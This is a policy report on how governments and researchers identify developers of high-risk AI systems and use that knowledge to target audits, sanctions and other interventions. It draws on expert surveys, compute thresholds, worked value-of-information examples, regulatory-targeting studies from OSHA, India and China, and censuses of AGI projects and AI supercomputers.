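# Identifying the developers of high-risk AI systems and using that knowledge to target interventions

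## What it means to identify the developers of high-risk AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually reaches the public through a chain of organisations. One company trains a model by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data until the resulting software can write, program or recognise images. Another company builds the model into a product, and a third may rent out the computers it all runs on. The developer is whoever builds or trains the system. Identifying the developers of high-risk AI means finding out which organisations or people do this for systems that could cause severe harm. Governments, courts and safety researchers want to know because many of the measures they can use, such as inspections and lawsuits, must be directed at a specific organisation or person.

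The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are mostly publicly known. These models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms producing them at five to ten. It is harder to identify small groups that retrain somebody else's model, companies that keep a system for internal use, and projects that nobody announces. It is also somewhat unclear what "identify" means.

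### Three questions behind "who builds it?"

Identifying who builds high-risk AI systems now means listing the current developers. Most of the evidence is commercial: released models, company filings, data centres and chip purchases. The list can be wrong because it omits a developer or is out of date.

Identifying who could soon build a high-risk AI system means making a forecast from evidence of means and intentions, such as money, computing power, staff and stated plans. An organisation can belong on the list without ever building anything dangerous, so the forecast is a poor basis for punishing anyone, though a good basis for an early conversation.

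Attribution means finding out whose system caused a particular harm. An investigator starts from the event and works backwards through logs, accounts and payments. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's network. A complete list of ten frontier developers would give the hospital ten suspects, but the list might not include the right one if the intruder ran a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. In that case, the investigator would also have two parties to identify, the company that trained the original model and the person who modified it.

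### What counts as "high-risk"

In the broad sense, a high-risk system is one that could cause severe harm through misuse or failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, two of which illustrate this sense. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or cyber-offence, that could do mass harm through misuse, accident or the system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The experts' mean estimate was that, without additional safeguards, each category had about a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions and may be high, because, as the paper notes, specialists often assign higher probabilities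 to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

The EU AI Act defines "high-risk" more narrowly, based mostly on how a system is used. The category includes systems for screening job applicants, scoring credit, deciding school admissions and policing borders. A simple program that ranks CVs can therefore be high-risk under the Act, while a model that is very good at finding software flaws does not qualify for that reason alone. The Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models separately.

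So the two senses produce quite different lists. The broad one yields the frontier companies, plus whoever makes small tools with a dangerous speciality. The EU's yields sellers of recruitment, banking and education software, many of whom have never trained a large model. Laws about use can also pull in organisations that develop nothing at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is House Bill 1709, a Texas proposal under serious consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects someone's access to jobs or services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have owed an assessment merely for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (They imagine a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses among users. A larger employer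 would make the same point.)

Even people who worry only about the most powerful models use terms with slightly different meanings. US Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use foundation models", the EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and researchers and companies mostly prefer "frontier models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these terms overlap but are not synonyms. A developer's models can therefore fall under one term but not another.

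### Developers, deployers and compute providers

Saeri and colleagues had to separate the organisations in the chain before they could ask who is responsible for what. Their definitions, which draw on American and Australian government standards, distinguish seven actors:

- A general-purpose AI developer creates foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks.
- A specialised AI developer creates systems for a particular application or industry.
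- A deployer puts AI systems into products or services, whether inside its own organisation or for customers and the public.
- An infrastructure provider supplies computing power, cloud services or data for training and running AI.
- A user relies on AI systems without significantly modifying them.
- A governance actor makes or enforces laws, standards or guidelines.
- An affected stakeholder feels the effects of AI decisions or outputs indirectly.

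One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer, because it trains its models and also offers them to the public through ChatGPT. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is only a deployer. The EU's word "provider" covers a developer that also puts its system on the market or into service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) stresses that the company that trains a model is generally neither the company that runs it for customers nor the person typing the requests. It also adds a role for people who fine-tune a model (train it further) or build tools around it. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards is hard to place among the seven roles. "User" no longer fits, since the modification is significant. "Specialised developer" is probably the nearest match, though it is also the label such a person has most reason to avoid.

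The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked the experts to rate it from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors received the same on most of them. Affected stakeholders, who along with users were the most exposed to harm, mostly received 2 or 3.

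Not everyone on the panel agreed. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers are held responsible for stabbings, they will sell only blunt knives, and a determined attacker will use a club instead. The median ratings supported the opposing view, that upstream companies choose the design, so measures taken there can reduce many harms at once. More data would not settle this disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues describe as largely normative because it concerns how much blame should pass back along the chain. They also did not ask whether any particular measure would work. The ratings are therefore decent evidence that experts want developers held to account, but much weaker evidence that pressure on developers would reduce the harm.

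The findings are unclear about how much responsibility infrastructure providers bear. The discussion describes their responsibility as "comparatively low" in one passage but includes them among actors with "moderate to high" responsibility in another. Part of the problem may be that the category combines companies that rent out computers with companies that supply data. Companies that rent out computers are useful for identifying developers, regardless of how much responsibility they bear, because they know their large customers. Ansari reviews proposals to make them check who those customers are and keep records, so that a regulator could learn a developer's name from a business that had no part in designing the system.

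### Why lawmakers count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

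6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is slightly below the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and well below the 10^26 threshold in several American laws and proposals.

A count of training operations is a practical threshold, although it does not measure danger. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically spares small developers. Compute also leaves traces outside the company. When progress depends on scale, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators can follow scarce chips and energy to the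 companies using them, and can roughly predict a new model's capabilities. There are also few runs to follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a handful of companies capable of frontier training, each doing it once or twice a year.

The correlation has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation during inference, when the model is in use. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed that month. None of the EU, US federal and UK regimes that Ansari surveyed imposes a duty tied to inference.

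Counting computation is also difficult. It is not obvious whether the total should include the computation that generated artificial training data, or how to count a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier copy of the model. Developers near a threshold have a reason to prefer whichever answer keeps them under it, and according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact figure.

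This sort of drift happened with American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Officials had to revise that speed six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the case to illustrate "governance misspecification", where the feature named in a law stops tracking what lawmakers cared about.

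Training compute is still useful for finding developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists "initial filter" among the functions of a threshold, which seems about right. A threshold identifies current builders of very large models, but it will tend to miss people who make small or modified ones, and an investigator cannot use it to find out whose model broke into the hospital.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define which companies are covered than which models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so a list of companies should need less updating. It would also exclude more small developers than a compute threshold does. This is partly intentional, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate scarce regulatory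 attention on the largest firms, but finding the maker of a cheap system built for abuse will require another method.

### Why the builder's character matters

A list of developers' names is little help in deciding how to intervene. Matthijs Maas addresses this gap in LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review. He calls the features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial "strategic parameters". Some are technical, such as how fast AI will advance. Others concern governance, such as whether a state has the staff to enforce a law. A third group, the *deployment parameters*, covers who is likely to develop advanced AI and how they are likely to develop and use it.

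Maas includes under this heading the size and location of the research field, the distribution of chips and talent, the shape of the supply chain, and the developers' dispositions and values. A list of companies can easily omit the last item. Some of the literature he surveys expects AI companies to "race forward" while making only a "naive safety effort", and whether a given company fits that description affects which interventions will work. A cautious developer that lacks expertise may welcome help with testing. One that understands the danger but fears its rivals might accept limits if they did too, and one that does not care about the danger will probably respond only to penalties. If the developer is a government, a foreign court order is unlikely to achieve much, and diplomacy may be the only option.

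Maas's review surveys a field, so it does not test whether better knowledge of developers has led to better policy. Still, it is hard to deny that policy depends on this knowledge. How much partial or uncertain knowledge is worth remains an open question and needs a separate calculation.

### Which interventions need a name

Some measures cannot begin until somebody has identified a developer, though they need different things from the identification:

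- An audit needs a company whose records, staff and models the auditor can examine, so it relies on a census of current builders.
- A licence has a name on it, but the applicant supplies that name. The regulator's problem is the developer who never applies.
- A sanction, such as a ban on selling chips to a particular firm, needs the firm's legal identity and preferably those of its subsidiaries, or the goods will go to a sister company.
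- A lawsuit over past harm needs a defendant and evidence connecting that defendant to the harm. This is where attribution matters most.
- Safety help, such as security advice or shared testing methods, does the most good before a dangerous system exists. A forecast will do, and a mistaken guess costs little beyond some wasted effort.
- Negotiation needs someone with the authority to stop or change the project, who may not be the person running it.

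Other measures work even on people nobody has identified. A general rule applies to everyone who does a certain thing, so identity fraud is a crime whichever model wrote the message. A legislature can require every cloud company to check its largest customers without itself knowing who they are. Defences also work without identifying developers. Once a hospital repairs a flaw in its software, no attacker can use that flaw, even one whose AI system came from a developer that no census has found. A laboratory can screen orders for synthetic DNA without knowing which AI system helped to design the sequence.

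The division is less clear once someone breaks a general rule. Parliament can ban an activity without knowing who does it, but a prosecutor enforcing the ban has to find out who broke it.

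## How partial knowledge changes the choice of intervention

A government often has to act while it only suspects who is building a dangerous system. It can choose a measure to suit the likeliest suspect, or it can spend time and money finding out more. Decision theorists put a figure on the second option, called the value of information. To calculate it, list every signal that might arrive, such as an intelligence report pointing to a particular country. For each signal, work out which action would then be best and what result to expect from it. Average those results, weighting each by the probability of its signal, and subtract the expected result of the best action chosen without any signal. With s for a signal, a for an action and U for the result, the formula is:

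value of information = Σ P(s) × max E[U(a) | s] − max E[U(a)]

Each "max" means choosing the best available action, so a fact that could not change a decision has no value for that decision, however hard the fact was to discover.

### One developer, two possible locations

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main danger comes from one developer, and officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that this developer is domestic and a 40 per cent chance that it is foreign. They have the staff and political support for only one measure, either a domestic safety law or a control on chip sales.

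| Measure | Harm prevented if the developer is domestic | Harm prevented if the developer is foreign | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 50% | 0% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Chip control | 10% | 30% | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

Without further knowledge, officials should pass the law. If they could first learn whether the developer is domestic or foreign, they would pass the law against a domestic developer and control chips against a foreign one. The expected result would rise to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so knowing for certain would add 0.12, or 12 per cent of the total harm.

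Suppose officials have a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the developer is domestic or foreign. The probability that it indicates a domestic developer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Officials should then be about 86 per cent sure that the developer is domestic, and the law has an expected result of 0.429. The probability that the source indicates a foreign developer is 0.44. Officials should then be about 73 per cent sure that the developer is foreign, and the chip control is the better choice, with an expected result of 0.245. The average over both signals, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.348, so the source provides two-fifths of the value of certainty.

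A source that is right 60 per cent of the time does not help, because officials would pass the law whatever it reported. Even a report that the developer is abroad only brings the odds to fifty-fifty, and at those odds the law (0.25) still beats the chip control (0.20). With these numbers, a source becomes useful only once it is right more than two-thirds of the time, so an agency could work hard to raise a source's accuracy from 55 to 65 per cent without improving the decision.

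Weak evidence can also do harm if officials trust it too much. If they had controlled chips whenever the 60 per cent source indicated that the developer was abroad, the expected result would have been 0.276, worse than if they had ignored the source. LawAI's literature review lists a historical case that may fit, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1962, when the United States built up its long-range missiles because of a possibly mistaken belief about what its rival was doing.

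This calculation assumes that officials must choose one measure. If they could use both and the effects added up, they would prevent 60 per cent of the harm from a domestic developer and 30 per cent from a foreign one, for an expected result of 0.48. That is better than the expected result of using one measure with perfect knowledge, so learning the developer's location would be worth nothing.

### Five audits for fifty developers

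Most regulators have to choose which developers to examine, because they lack the staff to examine them all. In another invented case, five of 50 developers are high-risk. The regulator can audit only five developers, and it always recognises a high-risk developer when it audits one. If it picks at random, it will find 5 × 5/50 = 0.5 high-risk developers on average.

If the regulator instead has a list of ten suspects, four of which are high-risk developers, five random picks from the list will find an average of 5 × 4/10 = 2, four times as many as without the list. The list helps this much even though six of its ten names are wrong and it omits one high-risk developer.

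The list's coverage, the share of all high-risk developers that it contains, is four out of five, or 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its names that are high-risk, is four out of ten, or 40 per cent. With only five audits, precision determines how many high-risk developers the regulator finds. With ten, the regulator could audit the whole list and find all four, and coverage would become the limit because the fifth developer is not on the list. Adding names usually raises coverage but lowers precision; a list of all 50 developers would have full coverage but would not help the regulator choose among them.

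Real lists of targets can include safe firms and miss dangerous ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has long chosen many of its targets by their injury rates. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, using injury rates alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules. It also misses dangerous firms that report their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. An AI regulator that looked only at past incidents would often miss dangerous developers, because the harms it most wants to prevent may not have happened before.

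Sometimes the gap in coverage is deliberate. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for highly capable foundation models that could endanger public safety. Their definition excludes narrow models that could do the same, such as one built to find more toxic chemicals, because they thought more specific laws would suit those better. They may well be right, but a regulator using their definition still needs someone else to look for the makers of narrow models.

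### What inspectors in other industries have found

Regulators outside AI commonly choose targets by risk. *Risk-based regulation for all* (2022) describes the basic method, in which regulators weigh the probability that a firm is breaking the rules against the consequences if it is, and send inspectors where they can achieve most. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration struggled to inspect every drug plant within a fixed interval. Lawmakers later replaced the interval with a schedule based on a model that selects sites by risk.

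*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in India that measured the value of a regulator's judgement in choosing which plants to inspect. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a group of industrial plants, on condition that the extra visits went to plants at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. When the regulator chose, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

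Duflo and her co-authors then built a model of the regulator's choices and used the experiment to set its key parameters. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model being roughly right. The assigned inspections did better even though Duflo and her co-authors judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

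Better statistics can also improve on a crude list. Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit all of them, software picked some at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared similar workplaces that were and were not picked, and found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

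Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied. The benefits were similar when they trained their method on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied it to the following four years, so the finding does not depend on hindsight.

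The difference between the two rules matters more than the similar results suggest. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, explains that inspecting a workplace with a terrible record may not do the most good, because only some employers respond to inspections. AI developers may vary at least as much in how they respond. An audit could do more good at a moderately dangerous company that fixes the problems it finds than at a more dangerous one that ignores them, though the more dangerous company might then call for a penalty.

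Not every attempt has clearly worked. Chicago used a forecasting model to decide which food businesses its inspectors should visit first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) looked for a drop in public complaints as a sign that inspectors were catching serious violations sooner, but the data were inconclusive. It also criticises judging such a model by its hit rate, the proportion of visits that turn up a violation, because a high rate means both that inspectors are going to the right places and that businesses are still breaking the rules.

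How far these results apply to AI is debatable. OSHA could estimate risk from the injuries that thousands of workplaces reported every year. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of large companies, and so far there has been no series of catastrophes from which to estimate each company's risk. The regulator will probably have to rely on the judgement of its staff, as the Indian regulator did, so the Indian result seems more relevant.

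### When developers respond to the list

The calculations above assume that developers stay as they are. In practice a developer that expects an audit may try to avoid one.

Evasion means changing the signal without removing the danger. In the example of 50 developers, suppose two of the four high-risk developers on the list learn what put them there and make themselves look harmless. Two harmless developers take their places. The regulator now finds an average of 5 × 2/10 = 1 high-risk developer, half as many as before. Coverage has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent and precision from 40 to 20 per cent. The regulator still finds twice as many as it would by random selection, but it may not notice that the list has become less accurate, because the number of names is unchanged.

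Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Herding Cats* (2021) ran statistical tests for manipulation on firms' reports to a large industrial energy-saving programme in China, and found signs that firms had deliberately exaggerated their performance. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues checked whether employers under-reported injuries to stay off OSHA's target lists. If many did, an unusual number of workplaces should have reported injury rates just below the cut-off, but the researchers found no such cluster.

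OSHA's design may explain the honest reporting. The agency audited a random sample of reports and fined employers heavily for inaccurate ones. The cut-offs usually changed from year to year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so an employer could hardly know what figure to aim for. Compute thresholds for AI are close to the opposite, because they are published in law in advance and developers count their own compute.

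Displacement is different, because the regulated firm does change its behaviour, but the activity moves to someone outside the list. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced this through China's Top 1,000 programme, which required the largest energy users in the most energy-intensive industries to cut consumption. These firms accounted for 47 per cent of China's industrial energy use in 2004. The study compared them with similar firms that were regulated only in later years.

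The listed firms reduced their energy use by about 16 per cent, but they did it by producing about 20 per cent less, with no measurable gain in efficiency. Chen and his co-authors used business registration records to find unlisted firms with the same owners. Those firms raised their output by about 12 per cent, enough to replace 40 per cent of the listed firms' lost production. The increase appeared only in affiliates in the same narrow line of business, as one would expect if owners were moving production between factories. Unrelated competitors also expanded. After accounting for these shifts, the researchers estimate that the programme cut total energy use by 4 per cent.

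In the study's economic model, setting targets for whole conglomerates instead of single firms saved 10 per cent more energy for the same loss of welfare, using ownership data that was already public. The extra saving is in effect the value of that information. The AI equivalent of shifting steel production to a sister plant would be training a model at an unlisted subsidiary or partner. This should be harder, because the affiliate would need enough chips and staff of its own, but a regulator that listed companies without checking who owned them would encourage it.

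### Targeted measures against general rules

The most practical reason to target interventions is that regulators have too few staff. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review. If they treated every workplace equally, almost none of the worst would get a visit in a given year. An AI regulator is also short of people who can understand what they are inspecting.

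Targeting also spares other companies the burden of intervention. A large company can manage an audit that would overwhelm a small one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that start-ups unable to undergo even a fairly light audit might decide not to launch a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that lawmakers who want to encourage such companies could exempt businesses with few employees or low revenue. The Chinese evidence also supports regulating fewer firms. In the model that Chen and colleagues used, adding more firms and tightening the targets for those already regulated offered similar trade-offs, so a government short of administrators would do better to tighten the targets.

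General rules, by contrast, also bind developers that nobody has identified, and a developer gains nothing by moving work to an affiliate if the same rule applies there.

The invented example allows a rough comparison between targeted audits and a general rule. If the five high-risk developers are equally dangerous and an audit prevents all the harm a developer would cause, targeted audits that find two of them prevent 40 per cent of the harm. A general rule would do better only if it reduced every developer's harm by more than 40 per cent. If evasion means the audits find only one developer, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

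A sceptic would reply that developers may ignore a rule if they expect no inspection, and the OSHA data give this some support. Workplaces just above a cut-off for the target list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Yet among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards, so the threat of inspection alone seemed to change nothing. But Johnson and colleagues report that OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so many may never have felt threatened. A well-publicised rule with heavy penalties could still deter developers.

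How much a general rule gains over a targeted one depends on how concentrated the danger is. In the Chinese case, a tax on all the affiliates of the largest conglomerates performed only slightly worse than a tax on everyone's energy use, because the conglomerates used so much of the energy. A factory that the authorities overlooked did damage roughly in proportion to its size, but the harm an AI developer can do may not depend on its size in the same way. If a small group with a modified model could cause as much harm as a frontier company, omitting one small developer from a list could matter more than auditing several large ones. People who disagree about targeting often disagree about how concentrated the danger from AI is, and energy data can't resolve that disagreement.

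### Combining the two

OSHA's current programme combines a list of suspects with random checks. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the directive that governs it, tells the agency to draw up four lists:

- workplaces with high injury rates;
- workplaces whose rates were at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023;
- a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check whether the reports are reliable;
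- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send in the required data, so that employers cannot avoid inspection by staying silent.

The random samples address a weakness in any targeting system. If inspectors visit only suspected firms, they learn nothing about the others, and their next list will reflect where they looked last time. The analysis of Chicago's model warns that this kind of feedback loop can arise when an agency predicts an outcome it partly controls. Inspectors will usually find nothing at an apparently safe firm, but visiting a random sample of such firms lets the agency estimate how many dangerous ones its list is missing.

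To gain this knowledge, the regulator in the example has to accept finding fewer high-risk developers. If it uses four audits on its original list and one on a random developer among the 40 not listed, it finds 4 × 0.4 + 1/40 = 1.625 high-risk developers on average, instead of the 2 it would find by using all five on the list. After two of the high-risk developers have dropped off the list, it finds 0.875 instead of 1. The loss is therefore smaller when the list is worse, which is also when the regulator most needs the knowledge.

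OSHA considers its programme effective. Between April 2023 and December 2024 it led to 652 inspections, which found more violations per visit than other planned inspections outside construction, but about the same rate of serious violations. Neither figure counts injuries prevented, for which the earlier study by Johnson and his co-authors is better evidence.

For AI, a general duty to report could give regulators the names they need for targeted measures. Anderljung and colleagues recommended disclosure requirements, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators could find the appropriate targets. A regulator could then follow up on missing reports, as OSHA does, by making enquiries at companies that buy large amounts of computing power but never report a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the stronger incentive of making access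 to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. This would force companies that need those chips to come forward, but not someone retraining a downloaded model on a few ordinary chips.

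## Finding developers from public information: project surveys and counts of computing power

Someone with no legal powers can look for AI developers by reading papers and websites and listing the organisations that say publicly that they are building advanced AI. They can also count the traces left by the chips, electricity and buildings needed to train a large model. Researchers have tried both approaches, with rather different results.

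### A census of declared intentions

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every project working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum drew on 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, keyword searches and his own prior knowledge.

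*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the first survey with more sources. These included Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. A project counted as active if it had produced any visible update, such as a paper or a blog post, since the start of 2018. The survey excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much deep-learning work to review project by project, and it would have dominated the survey. This left 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries.

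For each project they recorded seven attributes, using only what they could find in public:

| Attribute | Findings for the 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Institution | 39 at least partly in private companies, 15 in universities, 6 in listed companies, 6 in non-profits, 3 in governments, 7 with no institution |
| Openness | 33 published code, 5 supplied it on request, 34 offered none |
| Military ties | 9 had identifiable ties, 2 had none, 61 unclear |
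| Lead country | 32 in the United States, 5 in China, 4 in the United Kingdom, the rest scattered or unknown |
| Stated goal | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 unclear (some gave several goals) |
| Safety work | 18 active, 12 acknowledged the issue without dedicated work, 4 dismissive, 38 unclear |
| Size | 30 small (about five full-time staff or fewer), 38 in between, 4 large (about 50 or more) |

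Fitzgerald and colleagues found military ties in nine projects but marked 61 others "unclear", which limits what anyone can conclude from the table. These ties mostly involved military agencies paying for basic research. They saw no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they treated the possibility of secret programmes as outside their scope.

Some of the attributes tended to occur together. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the second survey describes one cluster of companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and were active on safety, and another of university projects that aimed to advance knowledge and were mostly inactive on safety. The rest were small private companies with various goals and no visible safety work. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought policy should reflect these differences, with research review boards for universities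 and financial incentives for companies.

The clusters depend partly on what projects chose to say about themselves, and a mission statement is weak evidence of a developer's real disposition. The researchers counted only explicit statements and ignored context, so they recorded profit as a goal for just three projects, although 45 were in for-profit corporations.

Both surveys describe their totals as lower bounds, since they relied on open sources and the second searched mainly in English. Of the 39 projects that were new to the list in 2020, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the second survey found one more that was active then but had since stopped. At least 70 projects therefore existed when Baum counted 45, so he found at most 64 per cent of them. Six of the projects he missed had no public presence at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that they may have missed a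 similar number in 2020 for the same reason.

Most of the field's apparent growth came from more thorough searching. The headline total rose by 60 per cent in three years, but by the later method the number of projects only went from 70 to 72. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions supplied 26 of the 39 new names.

Of the 39 projects missing from the first survey, 37 were in the two smallest size classes, and the survey seems to have found every large project. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much of the danger from AI is concentrated in large projects.

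Relying on self-description can also lead a survey to include projects that aren't working on AGI. The researchers set aside another 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some of them may have used the term to attract attention.

### The 2020 list, six years later

In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's company xAI. Three of them are on the 2020 list. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind are both in the top size class, and Meta (then Facebook) is included through a research project called CommAI. The list also includes Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

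Anthropic and xAI are missing because they did not exist in 2020. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed in 2023. A census repeated every year or two would have found them.

The other omissions are a bigger problem for the method. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain, a research group at Google, but excluded it as insufficiently focused on AGI. Three years earlier, its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. The survey team also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba and Amazon and found none. Alibaba now produces the widely used Qwen models, and Amazon supplies Anthropic with one of the world's largest data centres. These companies were working on deep learning, which turned out to be the approach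 that mattered, but they did not call it AGI.

The list also overrated some projects. Two of its four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, and neither produced a frontier model. They ranked beside OpenAI and DeepMind because the researchers judged size largely by staff, and brain simulation employed many people. Fitzgerald and colleagues had warned that size might be a misleading proxy for the ability to build AGI, which also depends on talent, funding and computing power that projects often do not disclose.

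Suppose a regulator had used the list in 2020 to find today's five American leaders. It would have included three of the five, and its precision would have been three out of 72, or about 4 per cent. Auditing four randomly chosen projects would have reached 0.17 leaders on average (4 × 3/72), while auditing the four largest would have reached two. Most of the list's practical value therefore lay in its crude size column. This test is harsh because the surveys were a census and were not designed to predict winners. Still, anyone deciding in 2020 whom to approach about safety would have had to use them as a forecast.

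### Counting models and machines

Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, starts from what developers have already made. Its database of notable models includes estimates of training compute. If a developer reveals a model's parameters and training tokens, an analyst can multiply them together and then by six. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

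Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed achieved in practice, and 40 per cent is a common assumption. The database shows who has trained a large model only after somebody has announced it.

A list of machines can give earlier warning, because a company has to obtain the chips before it can train on them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed suitable chips on a single campus and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

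Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "H100 cluster" (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip), splitting the study period into 12-day windows. A language model then extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 possible systems, which people then checked. The team added entries from Epoch's model database and the Top500, a long-running list of supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

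Owners often disclose how many chips they have but not how much power the system needs. Pilz and colleagues filled the gap with a formula that multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.03, to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. xAI's Colossus, the largest system they knew of in March 2025, had 200,000 chips rated at about 700 watts each:

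200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

That is about as much as 250,000 American households use. For systems whose owners reported their power, the estimates correlated closely with the reported figures (0.97). Costs were harder to estimate because chip buyers negotiate discounts in private, and the true cost could be three times the estimate or a third of it.

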